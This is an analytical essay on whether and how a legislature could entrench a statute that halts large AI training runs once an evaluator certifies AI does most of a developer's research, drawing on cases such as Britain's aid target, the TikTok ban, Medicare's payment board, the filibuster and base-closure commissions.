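The International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015 requires Britain to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. In November 2020 the government announced that it would spend 0.5% from the following year because of the cost of the pandemic. Ministers at first said they would need new legislation, then decided they did not. In July 2021 the Commons voted 333 to 298 to accept the lower figure and a set of financial conditions for returning to 0.7%. In February 2025 a Labour government announced a further cut, to 0.3% by 2027.

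The 2015 act is still on the statute book. If the government misses the target, the minister must explain why to Parliament. Under the act, this is the only way to hold the minister to account, and missing the target does not make anything the government does unlawful. Because nobody can sue over a missed target, ministers who wanted to cut aid did not need to repeal the act.

The US law on TikTok looked far stricter. Congress feared that China could use the video app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. In April 2024 it voted by large majorities to stop app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it by 19 January 2025. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he first certified to Congress that there was real progress towards a sale. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline.

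On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok ban for 75 days. He signed four more orders that year to keep it unenforced, and Congress did not vote that year to delay the ban. TikTok kept operating, and in January 2026 a joint venture in which ByteDance kept a minority stake took over its US business.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the TikTok law, and courts are very reluctant to make the government enforce a law against someone else. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court refused to let two states sue for more immigration arrests. A rival app might have claimed that TikTok was taking its users, but it would still have been asking a judge to order the government to enforce the law against TikTok.

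The president's orders still left the companies at some risk, because penalties could reach $5,000 per user and a later administration might try to collect them. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their US app stores until February 2025, when the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not face penalties.

The first step in the example statute, the regulator's order to halt, is harder to ignore. Suppose the evaluator certifies that AI does 82% of a developer's research, and the regulator has not ordered a halt by the seventh day. Issuing the order is a specific duty with a deadline, so a US court could compel it. But a plaintiff would have to show that the delay caused them a concrete injury, and a general fear of AI would probably not be enough. A competitor already under a halt would have a better claim. In England, campaign groups could probably sue, as they did over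 the government's climate plans.

If the regulator gives the order and the developer keeps training, the case looks much more like TikTok. Someone in government has to ask a court for an injunction or a penalty, and judges would rarely force officials to do so. The developer's lawyers might still advise it to stop, since one administration's promise not to enforce the order may not protect it from the next.

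### AI laws that changed before they took full effect

Legislatures have already revised two major AI laws before the laws' main duties began. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, most rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were to apply from 2 August 2026. Rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices were to follow a year later. An amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

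The European Commission had argued that companies could not comply in time because the technical standards were late. This was a real problem. Postponement is milder than repeal, and it is easier to agree on because supporters can vote for it without giving up the rules. The delay gives opponents another 16 months to ask for weaker rules.

Colorado went further and replaced its AI Act before the original duties applied to anyone. The act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024 while voicing reservations, required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. These duties were due to start in February 2026, but in a special session in August 2025, legislators postponed them to the end of June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027, which relies more on telling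 people when an automated system has affected a decision about them.

Neither law had a trigger like the example statute's, since both began on a fixed date. But they suggest that an AI law is most vulnerable before its duties start, when companies that expect to bear the cost have strong reason to lobby against it and nobody has yet benefited from it. The example statute would stay in that position until the first certificate is issued, which might take years.

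### How long do laws usually last?

These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often triggers survive, because people remember the ones that failed dramatically. Statistical studies cover many more laws, but none separates triggers from other provisions.

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed the federal domestic spending programs that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. It found that programs were more likely to end when the party balance in Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created them. This suggests that a drafter should worry more about shifts in the party balance than about the passage of time. Because the study tracks spending, it can detect programs that Congress defunded without repealing. But its findings may apply less well to a halt to AI training, which, unlike most of these programs, does not pay for something people want.

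*Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, 2015) covers major repeals by Congress from 1877 to 2012. Repeals were most likely when the majority party was united and had just regained control after a long time in the minority. Such a party has had years to build up a list of laws it dislikes. The result fits the Conservative pledge on the Climate Change Act quite well, although the study covers only the United States.

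A count of repeals misses much of what happened to the triggers in this section. It could include the end of the Medicare formula in 2015 but not the 17 overrides before it. Britain's aid target and the TikTok ban would count as surviving laws because neither was repealed.

The most striking evidence that policies persist comes from Zachary Freitas-Groff's *Persistence in Policy* (2023), which traced more than 800 policies put to close referendums in US states since 1900. A measure that wins 50.5% of the vote probably has much the same support as one that wins 49.5%, so comparing narrow winners with narrow losers shows the effect of passage itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 65 of 100 narrow winners are in force 20 years later, and that 20 of 100 narrow losers are too, because the state later adopted them another way. Passing a measure would then have raised its chance of being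 in force by 45 percentage points.

Freitas-Groff's actual estimate was more than 40 points, and it was similar after 20, 40 and 100 years. He found comparable persistence in data on congressional legislation and on referendums abroad. The effect is large for votes that could easily have gone the other way.

His explanation makes the result less encouraging for an AI halt. He argues that policies persist mainly because people stop paying attention to them after the vote. A narrowly approved rule on dentist licensing, for example, can last for decades because few politicians think about it. They might also ignore the example statute for as long as AI does 30% or 40% of the research. But a certificate would draw attention to the statute within a day, and every legislator would have to take a position on it within a week.

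### Why are triggers easier to undo than ordinary laws?

Many ordinary laws create their own defenders. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, give the example of Social Security, the US pension program, which has no legal protection against repeal. President Franklin Roosevelt designed it so that people who had paid into it would fight to keep it. Anyone who proposes to cut it today faces tens of millions of voters who receive monthly payments.

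A dormant trigger has no such group behind it. When it takes effect, the people who lose something know exactly what they have lost. Doctors could calculate how much a 27.4% fee cut would reduce their own incomes. The benefit, a slightly smaller federal deficit, was too small to prompt anyone to call their representative.

Another difference is that pensioners keep receiving their Social Security checks if Congress does nothing, whereas inaction on the Medicare formula would have cut doctors' pay on a known date. Members who voted for an override could therefore present themselves as preventing a disruption, even though they were changing the law. Legislators who canceled an AI halt could make the same claim, because the halt itself would disrupt the developer and its customers.

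Gradual costs seem to help a law survive. The 2% Medicare cut and Britain's carbon budgets have both lasted longer than rules that required a large adjustment in a single year. Both also give the people affected time to adapt. The example statute imposes its whole cost on one company over 90 days, and that company might have billions of dollars of equipment standing idle.

That company's competitors would be the most obvious supporters of the halt, because they would gain three months to catch up. But their support would probably be lukewarm, since a developer whose own figure was 76% would know that the next certificate might be for its own laboratory.

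## What makes repeal slower or costlier without forbidding it?

A halt with lukewarm defenders can still last if enough people have to agree before anyone can remove it. A repeal bill goes through the same stages as any other bill, and its opponents need to win at only one of them. If every member of Congress votes, repealing a federal statute takes:

| Situation | House (435 members) | Senate (100 members) |
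|---|---|---|
| Nobody filibusters and the president signs | 218 | 51, or 50 and the vice president |
| Opponents filibuster and the president signs | 218 | 60 |
| The president vetoes the repeal | 290 | 67 |

The filibuster lets a minority of 41 senators block most bills, including a repeal, because ending debate takes 60 votes. They no longer have to keep talking to block a bill, as Mesa explains in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (2026).

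The president's veto is a higher barrier still, because a president who wants to keep a law needs the support of only 34 senators. A 1976 law let the two chambers end a national emergency without the president's agreement, but in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled that such decisions must go to the president for signature or veto. By March 2025 Congress had ended only one emergency by law, the one for COVID-19, according to Roll Call's *House majority rules* (2025). President Biden signed that measure in 2023 although he opposed it.

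A British government needs far fewer approvals to repeal a law. It usually has a majority in the Commons, the Lords can delay most bills by only about a year, and the monarch's assent is a formality. By convention, the Lords do not block a bill promised in the governing party's election manifesto. A year's delay would do little to protect a trigger whose first certificate might not be issued for five years.

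### The filibuster in late 2026

Greene (2026) writes in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, their largest majority since 2009 but still short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. The party is divided over what to do about the filibuster. On 1 December, its senators kept Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to abolish it. Schumer has not committed either way.

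A simple majority of senators can change the filibuster rule by setting a new precedent, a step reporters call the nuclear option. Vice President Vance would break a tie in the Republicans' favor, so Democrats would need 51 of their 56 votes. Four members of their caucus have publicly opposed outright abolition, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026). Abolition would also gain Democrats little for now, because President Trump can veto bills until January 2029 and they are 11 votes short of overriding him in the Senate. Trump himself spent much of 2026 pressing reluctant Republican senators to abolish the filibuster to pass an elections bill, but their leader, John Thune, kept saying he did not have the votes.

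The filibuster makes an AI trigger harder to repeal, but also harder to enact. Suppose 56 Democratic and four Republican senators pass the example statute in 2027 and the president signs it. If Republicans regain power in 2033 with 54 Senate seats and the presidency, they need six Democrats to repeal it. But the sponsors first had to win over four Republicans, which may be harder than finding six Democrats for repeal, because the law halts the country's richest companies.

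If Democrats win the presidency in 2028, abolish the filibuster and pass the same statute with 51 votes, the 54 Republicans of 2033 can repeal it by themselves. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, told Fox News that a rules change could be "a double-edged sword". A narrower exception for AI safety bills would have the same drawback, since a bill to repeal an AI halt is also a bill about AI safety.

A simple majority can sometimes get around the rule by using a budget reconciliation bill, which deals with taxes and spending and has strict limits on its contents. A plain repeal of the halt would probably not qualify, because its effect on the federal budget would be incidental. In 2017, however, Republicans used reconciliation to cut the penalty for going without health insurance to zero, while leaving the legal duty to have insurance in place. A later majority could try the same with the fine for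 defying a halt order, but this might fail because a fine that nobody has ever paid raises no revenue.

### Can Congress write slower procedures into the statute?

A drafter might add a clause such as "neither chamber may vote on repeal until 30 days after the evaluator has testified". Congress has often written rules for its own votes into statutes. But the Constitution lets each chamber set its own procedure, so members treat these clauses as chamber rules. Either chamber can change such rules for itself without amending the statute.

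In 2025 the House suspended the emergencies law's deadlines for two bills. The law gives a committee 15 calendar days to report a bill ending an emergency, and the chamber must vote three days later. Rep. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, had sponsored bills to end the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico. The Republican majority then adopted a rule that no more days that year would count as calendar days for these bills, so the committee's deadline never arrived. In 2021 a Democratic majority had twice waived the same procedures to avoid votes on ending the COVID-19 emergency.

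Republican leaders found the block harder to renew each time. In September 2025 they won over the last three dissenters only by shortening it. On 10 February 2026 the House refused another renewal by 214 votes to 217, according to Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026). The next day it voted to end the Canada emergency, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump’s Canada Tariffs* (2026). A procedural clause therefore has some value even though a bare majority can suspend it. Leaders have to ask their members to suspend it in a public vote, perhaps repeatedly, and a majority of two or three seats may not hold.

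Supporters of a halt could also ask the chambers to make repeal harder through their own rules. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* gives the example of a state legislature that cannot make the statute naming Springfield the capital unrepealable. Either house could still require several committees to approve any bill to move the capital, or require a supermajority at some stage. Courts have applied the rule against entrenchment only to statutes. In Congress, the House adopts its rules every two years, so an obstacle there lasts only until the next election unless the new majority wants to keep it. The Senate treats its rules as continuing from one Congress to the next.

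### Medicare's payment board

In 2010, Congress combined many of these protections in the Independent Payment Advisory Board, which it created as part of the Affordable Care Act. The board was to have 15 members, whom the president could remove only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. Every year, Medicare's chief actuary would compare the expected growth in spending per patient with a target. If expected growth exceeded the target, the board had to propose cuts. The health secretary then had to start carrying them out on 15 August unless Congress passed its own plan with the same savings.

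The law barred both chambers from considering any bill that would save less than the board's plan, and the Senate could waive this only by a three-fifths vote. A bill replacing the board's plan also had to include a prescribed sentence saying that it did so. The law provided only one way to end the automatic process altogether. A member had to introduce a joint resolution by 1 February 2017, using a title and a one-sentence text that the law dictated word for word, and three fifths of all members of each chamber had to vote for it. Loveland's imaginary Act on EU membership, which also prescribes wording and a narrow path to repeal, is about as elaborate.

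Opponents of the board told the Supreme Court that this protected it from repeal forever, except during one short window. The Justice Department disagreed, writing in a footnote that "nothing prevents Congress from abolishing the board altogether" (quoted in Attias, *Court Declines Medicare Payment Board Challenge*, 2015). The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board* explained that the House routinely waives all procedural objections to a major bill before debating it, so a clause abolishing the board could pass inside a spending bill and no one could raise a procedural objection. The House also switched off the board's procedures for itself at the start of the 2013, 2015 and 2017 Congresses.

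The board's seats stayed empty because spending growth never exceeded the target. Officials forecast in 2015 and 2016 that the trigger would operate in 2017, but the 2017 calculation moved the date to 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017). Empty seats would not have stopped the cuts, because the health secretary had to write a proposal if the board sent none. The example statute has no such backup, but a drafter could easily add one by naming a second official who must measure and certify if the evaluator does not.

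In early 2017 members introduced three resolutions in exactly the form that the law required, but Congress passed none of them. That November the House approved an ordinary repeal bill by 307 votes to 111, under a resolution that waived every procedural objection (Congressional Record, *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 849*, 2017). Senate leaders then put the repeal into a budget deal that they published on Wednesday 7 February 2018 (BioCentury, *Senate budget deal repeals IPAB*, 2018). The deal passed the House by 240 votes to 186, roughly 20 short of three fifths, and Trump signed it that Friday (ASA, 2018). It abolished the board, and the anti-repeal clause made no difference to the result.

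The ordinary stages of lawmaking had protected the board much better. The House had already voted for repeal in 2012 and 2015, but neither bill became law while the Senate or President Obama stood in the way. After 2017 few people would defend the board. The American Medical Association and more than 650 other organizations had asked Congress to abolish it, according to the AMA's *Divided Congress not acting on unified appeal for IPAB repeal*. Budget forecasters expected repeal to add $17.5 billion to Medicare spending by 2027, which looked small in a deal that raised spending limits by $300 billion over two years.

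The deal also exposes a weakness in counting votes. A senator who wanted to keep the board could have blocked a separate repeal bill, but blocking this one would have meant voting against funding the government. A majority that wanted to remove an AI halt would probably attach the repeal to a similar bill, and a president who supported the halt would then have to veto the whole package.

### An evaluator the president cannot dismiss

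Legislatures often protect a policy by handing it to officials whom later politicians cannot easily remove. For 90 years Congress could do this by letting the president dismiss members of certain commissions only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court largely ended the practice. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it held 6–3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed the restriction. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president.

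On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled for a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as a narrow one, that the administration had not given the governor a chance to argue her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the Court upheld the governors' protection from removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". An AI evaluator that Congress created in 2027 would have no such tradition to cite.

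The Court described executive power as carrying out Congress's instructions against private parties. An evaluator whose certificate forces a company to stop work probably exercises that power. The president could therefore dismiss the evaluator just before a reading of 81% was due and appoint someone who defines research differently. A private evaluator would be outside the president's control, but courts might object to letting a private body trigger a compulsory government order.

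Congress can still regulate how an agency reaches decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote on a commission with seats for both parties. These requirements make it harder for an agency to act, which is useful for restraining a regulator but unhelpful when a halt happens only if the agency acts. If a certificate needed four of five votes, two members could block it.

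A drafter could instead reverse the default:

*No developer may carry out a training run above the fixed size unless the evaluator has certified, within the last 90 days, that AI does less than 80% of the developer's research work.*

Under this version, dismissing the evaluator would stop training at every large developer within 90 days. The companies would demand a replacement, but they would also have a new reason to seek repeal, since a slow or understaffed office could stop training at a developer whose figure was only 30%.

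### Contracts that make repeal expensive

After *Winstar*, the federal government may owe damages to companies whose contracts it breaks by changing the law, but the new law stands. The Contracts Clause, which restricts only the states, can invalidate a state's repeal itself. In 1962 New York and New Jersey promised bondholders of their joint Port Authority that it would strictly limit its spending on loss-making passenger railways. In 1974 both states repealed the promise to raise money for public transport. The Supreme Court struck down the repeal under the clause in *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), by four votes to three, because the repeal was neither reasonable nor necessary.

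A state could try to protect an AI halt this way. It might sell bonds to build a public testing laboratory, pay the investors from license fees on large training runs, and promise them that the halt would stay in force for ten years. The promise would be vulnerable because courts distinguish a state's debts from its power to regulate. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court let Mississippi ban lotteries although the state had sold one company a 25-year charter to run them. A later legislature would argue that lifting a halt was also a use of its power to regulate. The investors would have a stronger claim if the state took away the fees.

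At the federal level, a contract can make repeal more expensive but cannot prevent it. Suppose the government agrees to pay a group of safety-testing companies $3 billion if Congress lifts the halt early. If members think lifting it is worth $10 billion to the economy, they will repeal and pay. A drafter cannot prevent this by setting the payment at $50 billion, because American courts generally refuse to enforce agreed damages far above the real loss. The people whom the halt protects have no contract, so nobody would owe them anything.

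### A treaty with a notice period

A treaty would give foreign governments a stake in the halt and answer the objection that rivals will keep training. Most treaties also set a notice period for leaving. The United States notified the United Nations in January 2025 that it was leaving the Paris climate agreement, and remained a party for another year. A similar period in an AI treaty would be about four times as long as the 90-day halt.

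The notice period binds the country internationally, but an American court would not necessarily enforce it. Under *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), treaties and federal statutes have equal rank, and judges apply the later one when they conflict. If Congress passed a law letting a developer resume training, a federal judge would apply it even if the treaty still had 11 months to run. In the United Kingdom, a treaty has effect in domestic law only if Parliament gives it that effect, which Parliament can later remove.

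The other countries could still respond by restarting their own training runs or restricting trade in chips. A majority might take that prospect more seriously than a domestic lawsuit. But the deterrent depends on other governments still wanting the halt, and some might welcome an excuse to leave. A treaty also needs 67 votes in the US Senate, seven more than it takes to end a filibuster.

### A list that takes effect unless Congress rejects it

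By the late 1980s Congress had found it almost impossible to close military bases, because every base had a member to defend it. It solved the problem by giving the choice to a commission. Under the 1990 version, the Defense Department proposed a list of closures and the commission revised it. The president could accept or reject the list only as a whole. If the president accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the entire list within 45 days, which the president could veto.

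Congress let all five base-closure lists between 1988 and 2005 take effect. The House voted 324 to 85 against the last attempt to stop one. A member whose district was losing a base could save it only by also saving dozens of others, and most members had no base on the list. Members had also agreed to the procedure before they knew which bases would close.

Medicare's payment board had a similar default, and Congress abolished it. One difference is that its cuts would have affected doctors in every district, whereas a base closure hurt a few places badly and left the rest alone. An AI halt is closer to a base closure in this respect. A drafter could make the two more alike by having the evaluator report on all large developers on the same day, in a single list that Congress must accept or reject whole. A senator who wanted to free a home-state company from the halt would then also have to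 free its competitors in other states.

The comparison has limits. Closing bases saved money that the Pentagon wanted for other purposes, so the executive branch supported the lists. A list of AI developers might include only one or two names. Congress also learned to avoid the procedure and has refused to authorize another round despite several Pentagon requests since 2005.

### Can the law create its own supporters?

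Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition that wants its climate rules to outlast it. The coalition could create tradeable emissions permits, which would give companies that own them a reason to oppose repeal, since they would lose money if a later majority abolished the system. A legislature could do the same with AI by capping the total computing power for large training runs and selling permits within the cap. A company that had paid $500 million for permits would fight a repeal that made them worthless.

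Permit holders would have no reason to fight for the halt, because they would be AI developers and a later majority could repeal the halt but keep the permits. Australia did something similar with its carbon price, which began in July 2012 along with tax cuts and higher pensions to compensate households. A new government abolished the price two years later but kept most of the compensation, so the households that had gained from the law had little to lose from its repeal.

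Levinson and Sachs also mention the opposite approach of weakening a policy's opponents. In their example, a climate coalition might drive polluting industries abroad, where they would have less influence on American politics. With AI this would be self-defeating, because a developer that moved its training abroad would escape the halt as well as the lobbying rules.

The most likely defenders of the trigger are companies that earn regular income from work the law requires. If every large developer needs a measurement each quarter, companies will have to supply auditors, monitoring software and secure facilities. They would earn money from the trigger for years before any halt, which would give it some of the steady support that pensioners give Social Security. But they would be much smaller than the developers, who would also be their customers.

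### Is seven days fast enough?

The example statute gives the regulator a week to order the halt after a certificate. Congress has passed laws in less time. President Biden asked Congress on 28 November 2022 to prevent a national rail strike, and he signed the law on 2 December. The budget deal that abolished Medicare's payment board was signed two days after it was published, although the repeal had been in preparation for years.

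In 2013 Congress rushed to relieve one effect of the automatic spending cuts triggered under the Budget Control Act. The cuts put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave from 21 April and delayed flights across the country. On 25 April the Senate voted to let the aviation agency move money from elsewhere in its budget. The House agreed the next day, and President Obama signed the law on 1 May, but the rest of the cuts continued.

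All of these bills had broad support. A divided Congress is much slower, even with 60 senators in favor of repeal. If one senator objects to a shortcut, the leaders must file a motion to end debate, wait a day, hold the vote and then allow up to 30 more hours of debate. They often have to do this twice, once to take up the bill and once to pass it, which takes about a week. A bipartisan proposal from October 2026 would cut the 30 hours to 12.

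A repeal that began after the certificate would therefore often come too late to prevent the order. Developers who expected the certificate would start sooner. If the evaluator published its measurement every quarter, readings of 68%, 73% and 77% would give opponents most of a year to prepare a repeal. Keeping the readings secret would give opponents less warning, though the developer would still know roughly what its own staff and models were doing.

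Developers could also go to court. Judges dismissed a doctor's lawsuit against the payment board because any harm to him depended on future events, and they might dismiss a lawsuit from a developer at 40% for the same reason. Once a certificate was issued, the harm would be immediate, and a judge could suspend the halt within days while considering the case, without any vote in Congress.

Repeal cannot restore the days a halt has already taken. If Congress repeals the statute on day 20 of a 90-day halt, the developer has lost 20 days but avoids the other 70. If it repeals on day 91, it spares the developer only a future halt. Even a completed halt only postpones the training run, since the developer can save a copy of the unfinished model and resume where it stopped. Rivals may have caught up by then, and some of the staff may have left to join them.

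The halt's most durable results would be the safety findings and security fixes made while it lasted. The statute could require the regulator to test the developer's latest model in the first two weeks, publish the safety findings and send them to allied governments. It could also require the developer to fix serious security flaws before resuming. A majority that lifted the halt on day 20 could not withdraw findings published on day 14, and its members would have to justify their votes in light of them.

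## Should one legislature try to bind the next on AI?

A constitutional amendment or a voter initiative can lawfully bind a later legislature, so some drafters will be able to choose whether to do so. The rest can only make repeal slower or more awkward. Both groups need a reason to think a later majority would be wrong to repeal the law.

### The living, the dead and the next Congress

In a September 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson argued that one generation may not bind another because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but must pass it on free of burdens. He calculated from French mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every law expires after that time.

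Jefferson anticipated the objection that the living can always repeal a law they dislike. He thought the power of repeal was much weaker than an expiry date, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can stop a majority from getting its way. On his view, even an AI halt passed in 2027 with no protection against repeal would lose its authority in 2046. With AI, however, rich and organized interests seem more likely to push a repeal through than to block one.

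*Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes Madison's reply that the living also inherit improvements made by the dead and owe something in return. Madison also thought that each generation tacitly agrees to the laws it keeps, according to Gilbert (2019) in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*. This tacit agreement does little to justify an entrenched statute, because leaving a law in place doesn't show that people accept it if they cannot repeal it.

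Jefferson's objection applies only after a generation, but an AI halt might begin three years after enactment, when many of the same members are still in office. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, raised a different objection in 1824 that applies much sooner. He argued that a legislature can find out what its own times require but can only guess what will be needed in ten years, so an irrevocable law takes a decision from the later legislators who know most and gives it to the earlier ones who know least. Bentham also suspected that politicians call a law irrevocable only when they cannot defend it on its merits.

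In *Temporal Limits on the Legislative Mandate*, Eule (1987) argues that legislators are agents whom the people elect for a fixed term, so they cannot give orders for the time after it ends. On this theory, ordinary statutes outlast the Congress that passed them only because each later Congress is free to repeal them and chooses not to.

Posner and Vermeule reply that company directors are agents too, and that they sign contracts that bind the company long after they leave. The comparison helps them less than they think, because a later board can usually break a contract and pay damages, much as Congress did to the savings institutions in *Winstar*. A later legislative majority short of two-thirds cannot escape a two-thirds clause by paying damages.

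Posner and Vermeule quote a 1997 article by Michael Klarman, another legal scholar, which condemns entrenchment as "inconsistent with the democratic principle that present majorities rule themselves". Klarman accepted that today's decisions unavoidably affect tomorrow's voters, but he objected to a majority binding later majorities when it could carry out its own policy without doing so.

Posner and Vermeule test this distinction on their park example. One legislature bans bicycles and requires a two-thirds vote to lift the ban. Another replaces the smooth paths with gravel, so a later majority must pay for new concrete before anyone can ride. Both measures keep bicycles out, but nobody thinks the gravel is undemocratic. A legislature could treat AI similarly by requiring every new AI chip to have a built-in limit on large training runs. A later majority could repeal that rule quickly but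 might need years to replace the chips.

The example shows that majorities constrain each other all the time, but not that every constraint is equally acceptable. A legislature can buy smooth paths and unlimited chips with a 51% vote. If the first legislature chose gravel only to frustrate the next one, Klarman could reasonably object to the gravel as well.

### What binding could achieve

Posner and Vermeule list six benefits of entrenchment, and several apply to AI. The main one is commitment. A lender may charge a government less interest if a later government would need a supermajority to default. Similarly, by the time-inconsistency argument from the first section, a developer has more reason to secure its systems before a halt if it expects the halt to happen.

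A binding commitment can also influence foreign governments. In Posner and Vermeule's example, a country wants to convince its adversaries that it will stay strong. It could station troops abroad, which would be awkward to withdraw, or pass a large military budget that only a two-thirds vote can cut. A later majority might prefer the budget to the troops. A country that wants others to halt their AI training has a similar problem, because other countries will not believe a promise that the next legislature could cancel.

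Entrenchment can also take a subject off the agenda. Madison feared that if laws lapsed regularly, people would fight over each one as its expiry date approached. A locked AI halt would spare legislators from reopening the issue each time the evaluator published a higher reading. Entrenchment can also make the law more predictable. Legislatures already use sunset clauses when they want more flexibility than usual, and Posner and Vermeule see entrenchment as the counterpart for subjects that need more stability.

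Gilbert adds an economic argument that does not depend on anyone being rash or corrupt. When a law changes, everyone has to adapt, including those who opposed the change. Suppose 60 people each gain 10 from a new policy, 40 people each lose 10, and everyone loses 3 by adapting. The majority gains 60 × 7 = 420, but the minority loses 40 × 13 = 520. The change passes by simple majority although it leaves the group worse off by 100, while a supermajority rule with a threshold above 60% would have stopped it.

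This argument is weaker for a trigger than for most laws, because a developer that escapes a halt carries on training, so adapting to the repeal costs it almost nothing. Gilbert also finds entrenchment less useful where changing a law costs the same however large the change is, because outdated laws then need large changes and entrenchment encourages small ones. An AI measure that had fallen several years behind the technology would need a large change.

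### Is the legislature really Ulysses?

Supporters of binding often compare a constitution to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him up and told them to ignore any later order to release him. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) quotes a seventeenth-century passage in which Spinoza applied the story to politics. He argued that a king's ministers obey him best when they refuse commands that break his own permanent laws.

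The comparison seems at first to suit an AI halt. A calm legislature passes the halt, but the one that receives the certificate has a week to act while share prices fall and the developer's lobbyists warn that a foreign laboratory is about to take the lead.

Jon Elster, the political theorist who did most to popularize the comparison, later doubted it. In *Ulysses Unbound* he credits this change to his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him that political actors only want to tie other people's hands. Elster thought this claim too strong, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view.

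Elster's examples are persuasive. In 1789 Louis XVI gathered troops around Versailles, where France's constituent assembly was meeting. The constitution of 1791 forbade the king to bring troops within about 59 kilometers of the legislature without its consent. Elster points out in *Ulises revisitado* that the king had no part in making that rule, so nobody was binding himself. Elster also imagines a 51% majority that favors strong property rights but expects to lose its lead. It writes those rights into the constitution and requires a 67% vote to remove them, which constrains its opponents but not itself.

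Governing majorities do sometimes bind themselves. In 1992 the Czech parliament barred the government from running the central bank, even though the government came from parliament's own majority. Sponsors of an AI halt likewise bind themselves if they expect to be in power when the certificate arrives, but they bind others if they expect to lose the next election.

Elster also doubted that a society can bind itself. Apart from a few international bodies, nobody outside it can hold it to its word, and tight restraints may provoke people to break them. Eule recalls an extreme case from the Book of Esther. King Ahasuerus had ordered the killing of the Jews in his kingdom and could not revoke a royal edict, so he issued a second one allowing them to fight back, and more than 75,000 people died. A majority that could not repeal an AI halt might likewise do something worse, such as closing the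 evaluator's office, which would leave nobody measuring the danger.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to the comparison on other grounds, which *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis 2009) sets out and then answers. Ulysses knows he will be out of his mind when he asks the crew to release him, but members of a later legislature may disagree with their predecessors in good faith, and the earlier view has no better claim to be what the community really thinks. The crew also follow an exact order, while judges applying a constitution must use their own judgment. Waldron adds that if the danger is a passing panic, a rule delaying the decision would deal with it and leave majority rule intact.

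The point about judgment applies only partly to the example statute. "Halt for 90 days" is as exact as Ulysses's orders to his crew, but "80% of the research work" leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgment.

Kis answers that Waldron's objections would also rule out elected legislatures, since representatives too disagree with their voters and use their own judgment. He argues that sane people may commit themselves to a procedure because it is likelier than the alternatives to reach correct decisions. On this account, supporters of an AI trigger need to show only that a rule written over many months would do better than a vote taken in seven days, not that a later majority would be irrational. That is plausible, but no AI trigger has yet operated, so there is no evidence from experience.

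### The same majority to enact and to repeal

Rappaport and McGinnis propose a test, which they call symmetric entrenchment, for telling useful entrenchment from a majority's attempt to protect its own preferences. A rule that needs a supermajority to repeal should need the same supermajority to enact. Entrenched laws are dangerous because their mistakes are hard to correct, and requiring a supermajority to enact them should produce better laws with fewer mistakes.

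The example statute's two-thirds clause fails this test if an ordinary majority enacts it. In the US House of Representatives, 218 members could enact the halt, and 146 could then keep it in force against the other 289. To meet the test, the sponsors would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the new Senate, where the 56 Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans to join them. The Swiss debt brake meets the test because the same double majority of voters and cantons that adopted it can remove it.

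Symmetry, which requires the same supermajority to pass a law as to repeal it, protects well against one party locking in its program but poorly against ignorance. If 290 members and their advisers all misunderstand how AI research will work in 2032, the size of the majority doesn't help. The condition may also rule out the laws that most need protection, those with narrower support, since a halt that two thirds of both chambers support today is less likely to face a hostile majority soon.

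### How AI changes the argument

Supporters of binding usually start from the fact that some harms are permanent. A developer can resume training after an unnecessary 90-day halt, but nobody can undo a disaster caused by a model that people no longer control. This difference is a strong reason to halt when in doubt, but a later legislature can see it too and halt without being bound. The argument for binding therefore works only if the later legislature would give the difference too little weight.

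Part of the argument's missing step is that lawmakers would face pressure not to act once the threshold is reached, because the developer's losses would be certain while the harm prevented might never become visible. Congress overrode earlier triggers, such as the Medicare fee formula, in similar conditions.

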